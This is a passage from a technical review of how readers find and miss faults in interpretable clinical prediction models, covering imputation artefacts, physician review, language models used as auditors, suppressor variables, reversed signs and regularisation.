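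To check their explanation, the researchers plotted how often MIMIC patients at each level received particular treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above about 150, which is where the risk begins to fall. Creatinine fits the explanation less well. The use of continuous dialysis increases sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6, but the risk is highest between those two points. Chronic illness could also explain the creatinine pattern. People on long-term dialysis live with very high creatinine, so a very high reading may indicate a stable chronic illness, while a moderate one may mean that the kidneys have just begun to fail.

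These treatment records come from the same patients as the curves. They show that care and risk change at similar levels, but they cannot show that the care lowered the risk. Lengerich and colleagues say establishing this would take prospective studies. The creatinine pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appears both in 78 hospitals in the 1980s and in Boston decades later.

Another of their examples fits the proposed mechanism poorly. In the pneumonia data, risk jumps as systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. The researchers take this as a sign of a treatment protocol, but a helpful treatment that starts below 80 should lower the risk there.

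### Traces of missing data

Faults caused by missing values are easier to confirm, because the evidence is in the dataset. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Zhi Chen and colleagues trained an EBM on an early release of MIMIC and looked at its curve for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous and values near 1,000 are healthy. The curve showed this, but it also had a deep notch at about 323, where the risk dropped and then rose again.

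The cause was imputation, which fills gaps in data with estimated values. About 60% of the patients had no recorded P/F ratio, and each was assigned the average of the others, 323.6. According to Chen and colleagues, clinicians skip this test when a quick look at the patient's fingertip suggests that oxygen levels are fine. The model therefore learned that a value of 323 meant a healthy patient. It would rate a patient with a measured ratio of 323 as safe, although such a patient is at elevated risk.

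The notch in the curve hardly affected the model's accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have exposed it. Editing the curve would not fix the problem, because healthy patients with imputed values and sicker patients with measured values fall at the same point on it. The researchers recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, before training.

More sophisticated imputation made the problem harder to see. The researchers tried one method that predicts each missing value with a random forest and another that averages the values of similar patients. Both gave the untested patients ratios well below 1,000, although most of these patients probably had healthy lungs. This lowered the predicted risk of patients with truly low ratios across a range from 0 to 800 instead of at a single value, so the curve had no notch to arouse suspicion. The researchers found the error by comparing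 the curves that different imputation methods produced and by plotting patients with imputed and measured values separately, which a reader with only the finished model could not have done.

The researchers also wrote a program to look for harmful averages. It calculates how abruptly the slope changes at each step of every curve, picks out the most extreme 5% or so, and checks whether any of these steps contains the feature's average. It flagged four of the 13 continuous features. One was heart rate, whose spike was so small that the researchers had missed it in the plot, even though they were looking for exactly this kind of fault.

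Reading a model can also help explain why values are missing. The researchers trained EBMs to predict which patients had no sodium measurement, and the strongest predictor was a missing bilirubin measurement. When bilirubin was present, its level made no difference. This fits how hospitals order blood tests, because the larger standard panel includes both substances and the smaller one includes sodium but not bilirubin.

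### A review of every curve

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe a review of an entire model in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, whereas researchers who report a striking curve have usually chosen it from many. The model predicts which patients will need intensive care again, or die, within three days of leaving the unit. The team trained it on 15,589 stays at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany. An automatic procedure had reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80 curves and five heat maps for pairs of features.

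Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on four grounds for objecting to a plot before reviewing any. They went through all 85 plots in four hours, or about three minutes per plot. They found problems in 33 plots, some of which had more than one, and removed 18, including all five heat maps.

| Ground for objection | Plots with the problem | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect impossible to interpret | 17 | 10 |
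| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |

The best-supported objection concerns partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One of its curves gave a lower risk to patients whose highest recent value was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team attributed this to how the hospital measured clotting in heart surgery patients until the procedure changed in 2019. The pattern would not hold for future patients, so the team removed all five clotting curves. They used histograms of the patients' values as well as the curves to recognise the change, but nobody had raised the problem before the review.

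The other removals are less well supported, because nobody tested whether the rejected patterns would have failed in new patients. Hegselmann and colleagues tested the reduced model on MIMIC, but they retrained it there first, so the result provides little evidence about whether the team had judged the original curves correctly.

They suggest that the review helped the model generalise. Its AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the removals, but a version with all 80 curves and no heat maps had already scored 0.681, so dropping the heat maps accounts for the whole gain. Removing the other 13 plots made no clear difference.

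Hegselmann and colleagues found at least a hint of one of the problems in most curves, so they removed a plot only when the problem was plain and affected many patients. They kept the age curve despite a peak at 60 that nobody could explain. They noticed that they tended to make up explanations without clear evidence. They were also more inclined to trust the model when a curve was hard to interpret, whereas an inspection calls for trusting it less. They expect that different reviewers would often disagree about what to remove, although they did not measure this.

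### Language models as readers

Large language models can go through curves much faster than a panel of doctors, and they have been trained on a great deal of medical text. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) wrote out each curve of a pneumonia model as text, giving the feature's name and the curve's height and confidence limits in each interval. The age curve, for instance, starts at −0.467 for ages 18 to 50 and ends at 0.503 for the oldest patients. The researchers showed GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI, one curve at a time and told it to look for anything abnormal. GPT-4 summarised each curve and then used the summaries to rank the surprises in the whole model.

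Its list had six features, including creatinine and sodium. For creatinine, GPT-4 suggested that there might be too few patients with very high levels, or that such patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated this as accurate and potentially useful. GPT-4 also raised a false alarm about blood pressure. It objected that the risk of death fell as blood pressure rose, on the grounds that high blood pressure is bad for people, but low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in patients with a severe infection.

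Another of GPT-4's answers contains an error, but Lengerich and colleagues, who develop these models, marked it as correct. They had asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old. GPT-4 found the height of the age curve at 82, which was 0.29, treated it as the patient's entire log-odds and calculated a 57.2% chance of death. The height is only one of the terms that add up to the log-odds. About 11% of the patients died, which corresponds to a baseline of roughly −2.1, so an 82-year-old who is average in other respects has a risk of about 14%.

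*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the basic skills needed to read a model's curves. GPT-4 read the correct height off a curve in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded in 3 of 75 and 9 of 31. Both models are now far out of date.

The more recent *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also tests reading rather than medical judgement. A language model saw only the printed form of a model fitted to artificial data and answered questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed 69% of the tests when the printout was an ordinary linear regression.

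### Reasoning or remembering

A language model that flags the asthma pattern may have learned about it from published papers, which discuss the pneumonia data even though the data have never been public. In 2023, Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the surprises in a pneumonia model without showing it any model, and it made up five and explained each one. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to examine.

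GPT-4's published list of six surprising features does not include asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease, so it is no evidence that GPT-4 recognised the asthma pattern. Creatinine is more informative, because GPT-4 was probably not trained on the round-number study, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*. The first version of that study appeared in May 2022, and according to GPT-4's own output, its training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 could still have learned from the 2015 paper that intensive care can make very sick patients look safe, and applied that idea to a new curve, as a well-informed doctor would.

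Changing a model's curves is a better way to test whether a language model is reading them or recalling what it already knows. Bordt and colleagues took a model of who survived the *Titanic* and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 described the swapped version correctly and called it counterintuitive. They also turned every curve upside down in a model that identifies a species of iris. GPT-4 again described the curves accurately, but its published answer recommends further validation without pointing out that the relations are backwards. A similar test for asthma would use a pneumonia model in which asthma raises the risk. A language model that still reported a protective effect would be repeating the known result instead of reading the curve.

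Planting faults at random also prevents an auditor from finding them by recalling a famous example. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, trained eight models, including logistic regressions, EBMs and opaque models, on data from a large stroke trial. They then made 24 faulty copies. Some predicted far too low a risk for one group of patients, while others reversed the effect of an established risk factor or had a large step at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, examined each of the 32 models three times. It saw no coefficients or curves, but it could submit invented patients and receive their log-odds, which is enough to reconstruct the curves of an additive model.

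Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts and nearly always listed it first. All three failures were on the same logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest of the reversals.

The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of medical judgement than the total suggests. Astra could detect a step or a badly predicted group from the numbers alone. Only the eight reversals required it to know what the effect should be. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 faults using a list of established risk factors.

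Astra also raised many objections that were not worth making. It reported problems in 21 of its 24 examinations of models without a planted fault. Across all the models, it reported an average of 22.5 problems per examination for EBMs, whose staircase curves have many more steps to object to, and 1.5 for logistic regressions. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems against the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real steps that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checked reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

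### What case reports leave out

Some of these finds are well supported. The notch at a P/F ratio of 323 sits exactly at the imputed average, and the hospital in Münster did change its clotting test. These cases show that people can find faults by reading a model, but not how often they do. Ten published finds could be ten out of a dozen faults or ten out of a thousand. Researchers who overlook a model's faults don't know they have anything to report, and those who find nothing wrong have little reason to publish. The small spike in the MIMIC heart rate curve is a rare documented miss, known only because a program checked the same curves.

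The case reports are also less independent than they appear. Caruana is a co-author of the round-number paper, the missing-data paper and both early papers on language models, and all four use the pneumonia data. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* presents the strange heart rate curve from those data and states that earlier users had not noticed the problem. Caruana's own 2015 paper had already described it, so a count of published finds could easily include it twice. The people who read the models also helped to develop them, so their success is a poor guide to how well a typical hospital team would do.

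Researchers have tested few of the reported patterns on new patients. Liu and Yang did so for the unexpected relationships that Astra found in the eight models without planted faults. They counted a relationship as holding if it was statistically significant and in the stated direction among patients who joined the stroke trial later. For comparison, they tested relationships from a conventional statistical search and random pairs of features. They also repeated the comparison using only relationships that had passed the same check on the training data.

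| Source of the relationship | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that passed the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Statistical search | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

Astra's surprises did only somewhat better than random pairs until the check on the training data removed most of them. The statistical search had an advantage because its list was shorter and included only its strongest candidates. Some of the relationships that failed may be real but too weak to reach significance in about 7,600 patients. Even so, the result is a reason to check that an odd curve recurs before accepting an explanation for it.

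The asthma pattern would also have passed this test as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics the same way, so recurrence alone does not make a pattern safe to use.

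## Mathematical results on what a coefficient can hide

Algebra can show which faults a coefficient hides, though case reports cannot show how many faults readers miss. In the examples below, the model is of the right kind, there are enough data, and the software has found the best coefficients. Even so, some of these coefficients could lead a reader to suspect a fault that isn't there, and others to miss a real one. The results concern what is visible in a model, not how well readers judge it.

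### Features that only cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One sensor picks up the signal of interest, s, mixed with interference d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the interference:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best linear model for predicting s has coefficients of 1 and −1 and makes no errors. The second sensor does not pick up s at all, yet its coefficient is as large in magnitude as the first sensor's. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

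A suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) considers interference that reaches the two sensors at different strengths. If the second sensor picks up only a tenth of it, so that x₂ = 0.1d, the weight must be −10. Standardising the features doesn't solve the problem, because the two standardised weights are nearly equal in size when the interference is much stronger than the signal.

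A channel that carries no signal can get a large weight even if it cancels only part of the noise. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a model distinguishes two brain states using two channels, only the first of which differs between the states. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding some of the second channel to the first removes part of the noise. The best model gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the brain state is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted sum. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

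Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have a medical example. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patients have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten at breakfast, which has nothing to do with who is diabetic. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. From these assumptions one can work out the exact log-odds of diabetes, which a logistic regression would recover from enough data:

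log-odds = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7

In this model, 50 extra grams of carbohydrate lower the log-odds of diabetes by 8, and the coefficient is correct. If two patients have the same glucose reading and one has eaten much more, breakfast explains more of that patient's reading, so the reading is weaker evidence of diabetes. A reader might wrongly object that the term implies a large breakfast prevents diabetes, but removing it would double the noise variance in the glucose reading and lower the model's AUC from 0.998 to 0.977.

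False alarms of this kind can also arise when people check a model for discrimination. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute only to remove that attribute's influence from another feature. Suppose a written test underrates applicants who take it in a second language by 5 points. The best model adds the 5 points back. Someone reading the coefficients sees a bonus for belonging to a language group and may delete the term, which leaves the test's bias uncorrected. Whether an employer may lawfully use such a term is a separate question.

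### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A backward model computes the signal from the measurements, and its weights are a recipe for extracting the signal. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in each measurement, which is what most readers want to know. In the linear case, one can convert a backward model into a forward one by writing each feature as a multiple of the model's output ŷ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with that output:

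xᵢ = aᵢŷ + εᵢ

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŷ eliminates the remainder (covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and is zero if they are uncorrelated). This leaves

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

These numbers form the activation pattern. In the two-sensor example, the output equals s, so a₁ = Cov(s + d, s) / Var(s) = 1, and the suppressor's value is a₂ = Cov(d, s) / Var(s) = 0. In the example with two brain states, weights of 1 and 2 give an activation pattern of 1 and 0.

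*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the conversion to models that predict behaviour from connections between 400 brain regions, and justifies it with much the same two-feature example.

In an ordinary least-squares regression, the errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so a feature's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the actual outcome. The activation pattern therefore contains only marginal associations, up to a common scale, and an analyst could compute them from the data without looking at the coefficients. Readers who know how each feature relates to the outcome on its own can compare that knowledge directly with the pattern, but they are then checking the data more than the model. With regularised or non-linear models, the two covariances can differ.

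Converting coefficients to activation patterns may be enough to reveal some faults. Asthmatics in the pneumonia data died less often than other patients, so asthma would have a negative activation pattern as well as a negative coefficient. The conversion would remove suppressors but still show the asthma problem.

### PatternGAM

Shape functions can act as suppressors too, so a curve that rises or falls steeply may belong to a feature with no relation to the outcome. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend activation patterns to additive models. They replace each feature in the formula with its curve, and the prediction with the model's total on the link scale (the log-odds, for a logistic model):

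aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

As Clark and colleagues explain, the original curves can have any scale, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. Their method, PatternGAM, therefore fits a separate small logistic regression for each feature, with that feature's curve as the only input:

log-odds of the outcome = bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

The reader then looks at the rescaled curve bᵢfᵢ + dᵢ. For a pure suppressor, bᵢ is about zero, so the curve becomes flat. If the full model uses a feature in the opposite direction to that feature's own association with the outcome, bᵢ is negative and the curve turns upside down.

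Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images for which the right answer is known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes these images. Each contains small Tetris-like block shapes under a layer of noise, and the model has to tell two classes of image apart. In one version the noise is smooth, so a background pixel gives information about the noise on top of a nearby shape and becomes a suppressor. A good explanation should highlight the shapes and ignore the background. PatternGAM did this significantly better than popular post hoc methods and the usual reading of an additive model's curves.

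Methods score well on the benchmark if they give suppressors no importance, which is what PatternGAM was built to do. The result shows that PatternGAM works as designed on known suppressors, but not that it helps anyone find more faults. Clark and colleagues also applied it to COMPAS, a reoffending dataset, and to a recent MIMIC release. Among the predictors of death in MIMIC, they identified a classical suppressor, a feature the model used in the opposite direction, and one that predicted death by itself although the full model hardly used it. These cases are only illustrations, because nobody knows the right answer for real data.

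PatternGAM also has limitations. It multiplies a whole curve by one number, so it can remove a notch at an imputed average only by flattening the entire curve. Martin and Haufe object that looking at features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. If an outcome occurs exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip predicts it alone, but together they determine it. This matters for additive models with pair terms, for which Clark and colleagues have a separate procedure.

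### Whether a suppressor's weight is a false alarm

*Scrutinizing XAI* concludes that suppressor examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This seems too strong, because the weight of −1 on x₂ is a fact about the model, which does depend on that sensor. Randomly shuffling the readings of x₂ raises the variance of the model's errors from zero to twice the variance of the interference. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats it as a defect that shuffling tests assign importance to suppressors, but they are correct to do so if the goal is to find out what could break the model.

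The model fails if the way the interference reaches the two sensors changes. A stronger heartbeat does not affect the output, because both sensors record it and the subtraction still removes it. But if the second sensor comes loose and reads zero, the output becomes s + d.

The diabetes model can fail in the same way. Suppose a clinic's patients switch to a breakfast that raises glucose by 0.1 per gram of carbohydrate instead of 0.4. A diabetic who has eaten 60 grams would now typically have a reading of 131. The model still subtracts the old breakfast effect, so it gives this patient a 28% probability of diabetes. Under the old conditions, it would have given a typical diabetic who had eaten the same amount a probability above 99%.

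In data from before the switch, the activation pattern for carbohydrate is zero, so it does not reveal this risk. Someone who relied on it alone would avoid the false alarm about breakfast preventing diabetes but could miss the model's dependence on what people eat. It is better to look at both numbers, because a large coefficient with an activation pattern near zero suggests that the feature is cancelling noise. The reader can then ask whether that noise will behave the same way where the model is used.

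Post hoc explanations have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists eleven methods that can give importance to suppressors, including LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of scoring how much each feature contributes to a prediction. An advocate of transparency can fairly argue that a hospital wouldn't avoid this problem by switching to an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

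### Reversed signs

A feature can have some relation to the outcome and still get a coefficient with the wrong sign. Take two blood markers that both rise with the severity of a disease. All variables are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the markers' correlations with severity and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with both markers, which gives two equations:

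r₁ = β₁ + r₁₂β₂

r₂ = r₁₂β₁ + β₂

Solving them for the first coefficient gives

β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose the markers correlate with severity at 0.4 and 0.6, and with each other at 0.8. Then β₁ = (0.4 − 0.48) / 0.36 = −0.22, and the matching formula gives β₂ = (0.6 − 0.32) / 0.36 = +0.78. The first marker rises with severity, but its coefficient is negative. A pure suppressor is the special case in which r₁ is zero.

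Analysts usually check for trouble of this sort with the variance inflation factor (VIF). For each feature, they measure how well the other features predict it and compute

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the others account for. The VIF is the factor by which this overlap multiplies the variance of the feature's coefficient. Many analysts worry only when it exceeds 10. In the example it is 1 / (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, so the check raises no alarm.

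A reversed sign need not come with a high VIF, because the VIF measures how uncertain a coefficient is, and this coefficient can be negative without being uncertain. With 1,000 patients its standard error is about 0.04, so −0.22 is more than five standard errors below zero, and more patients would only make the negative sign more certain. The formula gives a negative coefficient whenever r₁₂ is greater than r₁ / r₂. If the first marker's correlation with severity were only 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 between the markers would be enough to reverse the sign, and the VIF would then be 1.04.

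Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, observe that the coefficients of many linear models have signs that contradict expert knowledge because the features are correlated. An expert who rejects the −0.22 coefficient because the marker rises with severity raises a false alarm, since the coefficient holds the other features fixed and the marginal association does not.

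Mistakenly deleting the first marker would weaken the model only slightly in this example, because the two markers together account for 37.8% of the variance in severity and the second alone accounts for 36%. Deleting the odd term in the diabetes example weakened the model much more. A reader can't tell from a coefficient's sign how much deleting the feature would matter, but can find out by refitting the model without it.

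### Near-copies in a large dataset

Markers with a correlation of 0.8 still measure somewhat different things. Many datasets contain near-duplicate features, whose coefficients can be much stranger.

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset of 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The task is to predict that temperature from the material's chemical composition. The 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistical summaries of each of eight properties, such as atomic mass. The summaries overlap heavily. For example, the mean of the elements' atomic masses is usually close to the geometric mean.

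The researchers first fitted the model to 500 random samples of 810 materials each, or ten per feature. The coefficients varied so much from sample to sample that their standard deviations were often as large as the coefficients. Using 200 materials per feature removed most of this variation, and the model predicted well, with an R² of 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on new materials.

However, the coefficients were no easier to understand. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had coefficients with opposite signs, although both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction. One of the largest coefficients belonged to a version of the average atomic radius with a VIF of about 10,000, which means the other features predict it almost perfectly. Similarly, in a simulation of 40,000 particles in a glass-forming liquid, features that measured the same property over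 slightly different distances had coefficients of alternating sign.

Sharma and colleagues explain this by splitting the features into uncorrelated combinations, the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. The variance of each combination is its eigenvalue. For two features, the combinations are their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues of 1 + r₁₂ and 1 − r₁₂. The coefficients are then

β₁ = (r₁ + r₂) / 2(1 + r₁₂) + (r₁ − r₂) / 2(1 − r₁₂)

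β₂ = (r₁ + r₂) / 2(1 + r₁₂) − (r₁ − r₂) / 2(1 − r₁₂)

If the two features are nearly identical, their difference hardly varies and 1 − r₁₂ is close to zero. Dividing by it turns a small gap between r₁ and r₂ into a large term, which the formula adds to one coefficient and subtracts from the other. In the superconductor data, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00005, so least squares multiplies whatever lies along its eigenvector by about 20,000.

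The same small eigenvalue is why accuracy tests don't expose the problem. Adding 0.5 to one coefficient and subtracting 0.5 from the other changes each prediction by half the difference between the two features. If their correlation is 0.98, the variance of that change is 1% of the outcome's variance.

Most objections to such signs would be unfounded, since the model makes good predictions for new materials. The opposite signs might even be meaningful. The gap between the mean and the geometric mean grows as the masses become more unequal, so the two terms together may partly measure how mixed a material is. Sharma and colleagues say only that these patterns do not necessarily reflect meaningful contributions. Either way, a physicist who reads the two coefficients separately will learn nothing reliable about atomic mass.

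### What ridge regression changes

Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. In the formulas above, this adds the penalty strength, α, to every eigenvalue, so the difference between two near-copies is divided by 1 − r₁₂ + α. This hardly changes large eigenvalues but stops tiny ones from producing huge terms.

The table shows the result for two features with a correlation of 0.98 and a penalty strength of 0.1.

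| Correlations with the outcome | Ordinary coefficients | Ridge coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | +1.25 and −0.75 | +0.41 and +0.07 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | +0.25 and +0.25 | +0.24 and +0.24 |
| 0.48 and 0.52 | −0.75 and +1.25 | +0.07 and +0.41 |

The ordinary coefficients swap signs when the correlations shift by 0.04, while the ridge coefficients stay positive. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that, on the superconductor data, ridge coefficients with α at 0.1 varied much less between samples than ordinary ones, and their signs tended to match those of the features' own correlations with the critical temperature. They also proved that, under ridge, a generalised VIF cannot exceed 1/(4α), so a penalty of 0.025 is enough to keep it at or below 10.

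Ridge thus prevents many false alarms, but it is harder to define what a ridge coefficient measures. As the penalty strength α grows, the coefficients become proportional to the marginal correlations, so at moderate values of α each one blends a conditional and a marginal association. Sharma and colleagues warn that the coefficients can change drastically with α while accuracy stays almost the same, and they see no fundamental reason to prefer one value for interpretation. They suggest using fewer features instead.

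### Effects split among copies

Ridge can also produce misses. Suppose a hospital database records asthma in six ways, such as a diagnosis code, an inhaler prescription and a tick on the admission form, and all six always agree. Asthma then affects the prediction only through the sum of the six coefficients. If the sum that fits the data is −0.6, ordinary least squares has no unique solution. It could put −0.6 on one copy and zero on the others, or +5 on one, −5.6 on another and zero on the rest.

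Ridge regression favors the version with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is the even split. One coefficient of −0.6 has a square of 0.36, while the squares of six coefficients of −0.1 add up to 0.06. In a logistic model, a coefficient of −0.6 on asthma means that asthma cuts the odds of dying by 45%. With the even split, a reader instead sees six features that each seem to cut the odds by less than 10%.

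The signs are still wrong, so a reader who checks every sign can catch the problem. But people often start with the largest coefficients and stop when the numbers get small, and six entries of −0.1 could be far down the list. A reader who knows which features belong together could recover the −0.6 by adding their coefficients. Researchers who tested data scientists with planted faults included a redundant feature among the faults. Additive models also spread effects across features, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews several ways in which their curves can fail to be unique.

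### Where a deleted feature's effect goes

Suppose a reader does find a bad coefficient. The obvious repair is to delete the feature and train the model again. The formula for omitted-variable bias shows what happens next. Let the full model be

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + error

and suppose the analyst deletes x₂. Part of x₂ is predictable from x₁, so one can write x₂ = δx₁ + v, where δ is the slope and v is the unpredictable part. Substituting this into the full model gives

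y = (β₁ + β₂δ)x₁ + β₂v + error

The new coefficient of x₁ is β₁ + β₂δ. It has absorbed the part of the deleted effect that x₁ can carry.

In a linear risk score with invented numbers, asthma has a coefficient of −0.6 and wheezing has one of +0.4. Among patients who wheeze, 60% have asthma, compared with 10% of the rest, so δ is 0.5. If a doctor objects to the asthma term and the analyst deletes the feature and retrains, the coefficient for wheezing becomes 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.1. It is still positive, as a doctor would expect, so later readers have no reason to object, even though it now includes part of the asthma effect.

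The deletion also spread the error to patients who wheeze for some other reason. They never received the special care that protected the asthmatics, but their wheezing now adds only 0.1 to the score instead of 0.4.

With many features, the deleted feature's effect spreads across all the correlated ones, and each coefficient may change too little to notice. The VIF measures how much of a feature the others can reconstruct. If a feature has a VIF of 10, the others explain 90% of its variance, and retraining without it preserves that part of its contribution. This is why Caruana advises leaving a suspect feature in during training and editing its term afterwards.

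A coefficient of zero can be misleading for a similar reason. In the formula for two features, β₁ is zero when r₁ = r₁₂r₂. Suppose x₁ is membership of an ethnic group and x₂ is a measure of the person's neighbourhood. Their correlations with the outcome are 0.48 and 0.6, and their correlation with each other is 0.8. The model gives ethnicity a coefficient of exactly zero and predicts from the neighbourhood alone, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.8 with ethnicity. The coefficient is correct, but it does not prove that the model treats the groups alike.

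### Sign constraints

Some methods prevent coefficients from having odd signs. Ustun and Rudin's method for building small linear models lets users require chosen coefficients to be positive or negative. Other researchers use monotonicity constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. These constraints are meant to make the model agree with what experts believe. Ustun and Rudin consider how likely people are to use a model to be part of its interpretability, and experts are more likely to use a model that doesn't contradict them.

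For a single feature in a linear model, a sign constraint has the same effect as deletion. If the best coefficient for asthma is −0.6 and the analyst allows only positive values or zero, the best permitted value is zero. The model then fits its other coefficients as though asthma were not in the data. In the risk score above, the coefficient for wheezing drops to +0.1, which its own constraint allows. Every sign now agrees with medical opinion, so the model passes inspection, but the training data still come from hospitals that gave asthmatics extra care, and the effect of that care remains in the model.

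Constraints do not correct coefficients that have the right sign but the wrong size. The hypothetical condition in the pneumonia discussion had a coefficient of +0.30 instead of the true +1.35, and it would satisfy a constraint requiring a positive sign. A monotonicity constraint can also remove visible evidence of a problem in a curve. If the analyst forces the creatinine curve never to fall, its odd decline at high values becomes a plateau that few readers would question.

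If a coefficient has an unexpected sign only because of chance or nearly identical features, and the expert's belief about the sign is sound, constraining the sign adds information and can make the model more stable. In the example with two blood markers, forcing the first coefficient to be at least zero gives coefficients of 0 and 0.6 and reduces explained variance by less than two percentage points.

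To keep the warning and still get this benefit, an analyst can first fit the model without constraints, find the cause of any odd signs, and then add the constraints. Someone who receives only the constrained model can't do this, because its coefficients don't show which constraints conflicted with the data.

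## Equally accurate models with different coefficients

Two algorithms for fitting an additive model can produce equally accurate models with quite different curves, so a reader may find a fault in one model that would not be visible in the other. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters.

### Nine algorithms and ten datasets

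Chang and colleagues used nine algorithms to fit additive models to ten datasets, which ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 transactions in a fraud dataset. Six datasets were medical, including the 1980s pneumonia data. The table gives each algorithm's average AUC and a score for how well it recovers known curves.

| Algorithm | How it builds its curves | Average AUC | Worst-case fidelity |
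|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, visiting every feature in turn | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| EBM-BF | Small trees, always on the feature that helps most | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| XGB | Boosted trees with one split each | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| XGB-L2 | The same, but each tree may use only one given feature | 0.865 | Not tested |
| Spline | Smooth curves | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | Steps, with a penalty on each change in height | 0.864 | 53.8 |
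| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.853 | 20.3 |
| iLR | A separate height for every bin | 0.852 | 19.0 |
| mLR | The average outcome in each bin, rescaled | 0.835 | 1.1 |

The true curves in real data are unknown, so for the fidelity score the researchers kept the real features and generated artificial outcomes. They fitted a model with one of five algorithms, treated its curves as the truth, and used its predictions to produce new outcomes. They then measured the average distance between these curves and the ones each algorithm learned from the new outcomes. The best algorithm on a dataset scored 100 and the worst scored 0. The table shows each algorithm's lowest score across the five sources of outcomes, averaged over six datasets. The scores only compare the algorithms with each other, so FLAM's 53.8 does not mean that it got about half of each curve right.

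EBM, XGB, Spline and FLAM have average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their fidelity scores range from 35 to 54. The fidelity gap is widest on the pneumonia data. Spline and FLAM predict the real deaths almost equally well (0.852 and 0.853), but with artificial outcomes FLAM scores 64.4 for fidelity and Spline scores 3.6. Each algorithm does best when the true curves come from a model of its own kind.

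### Curves that disagree

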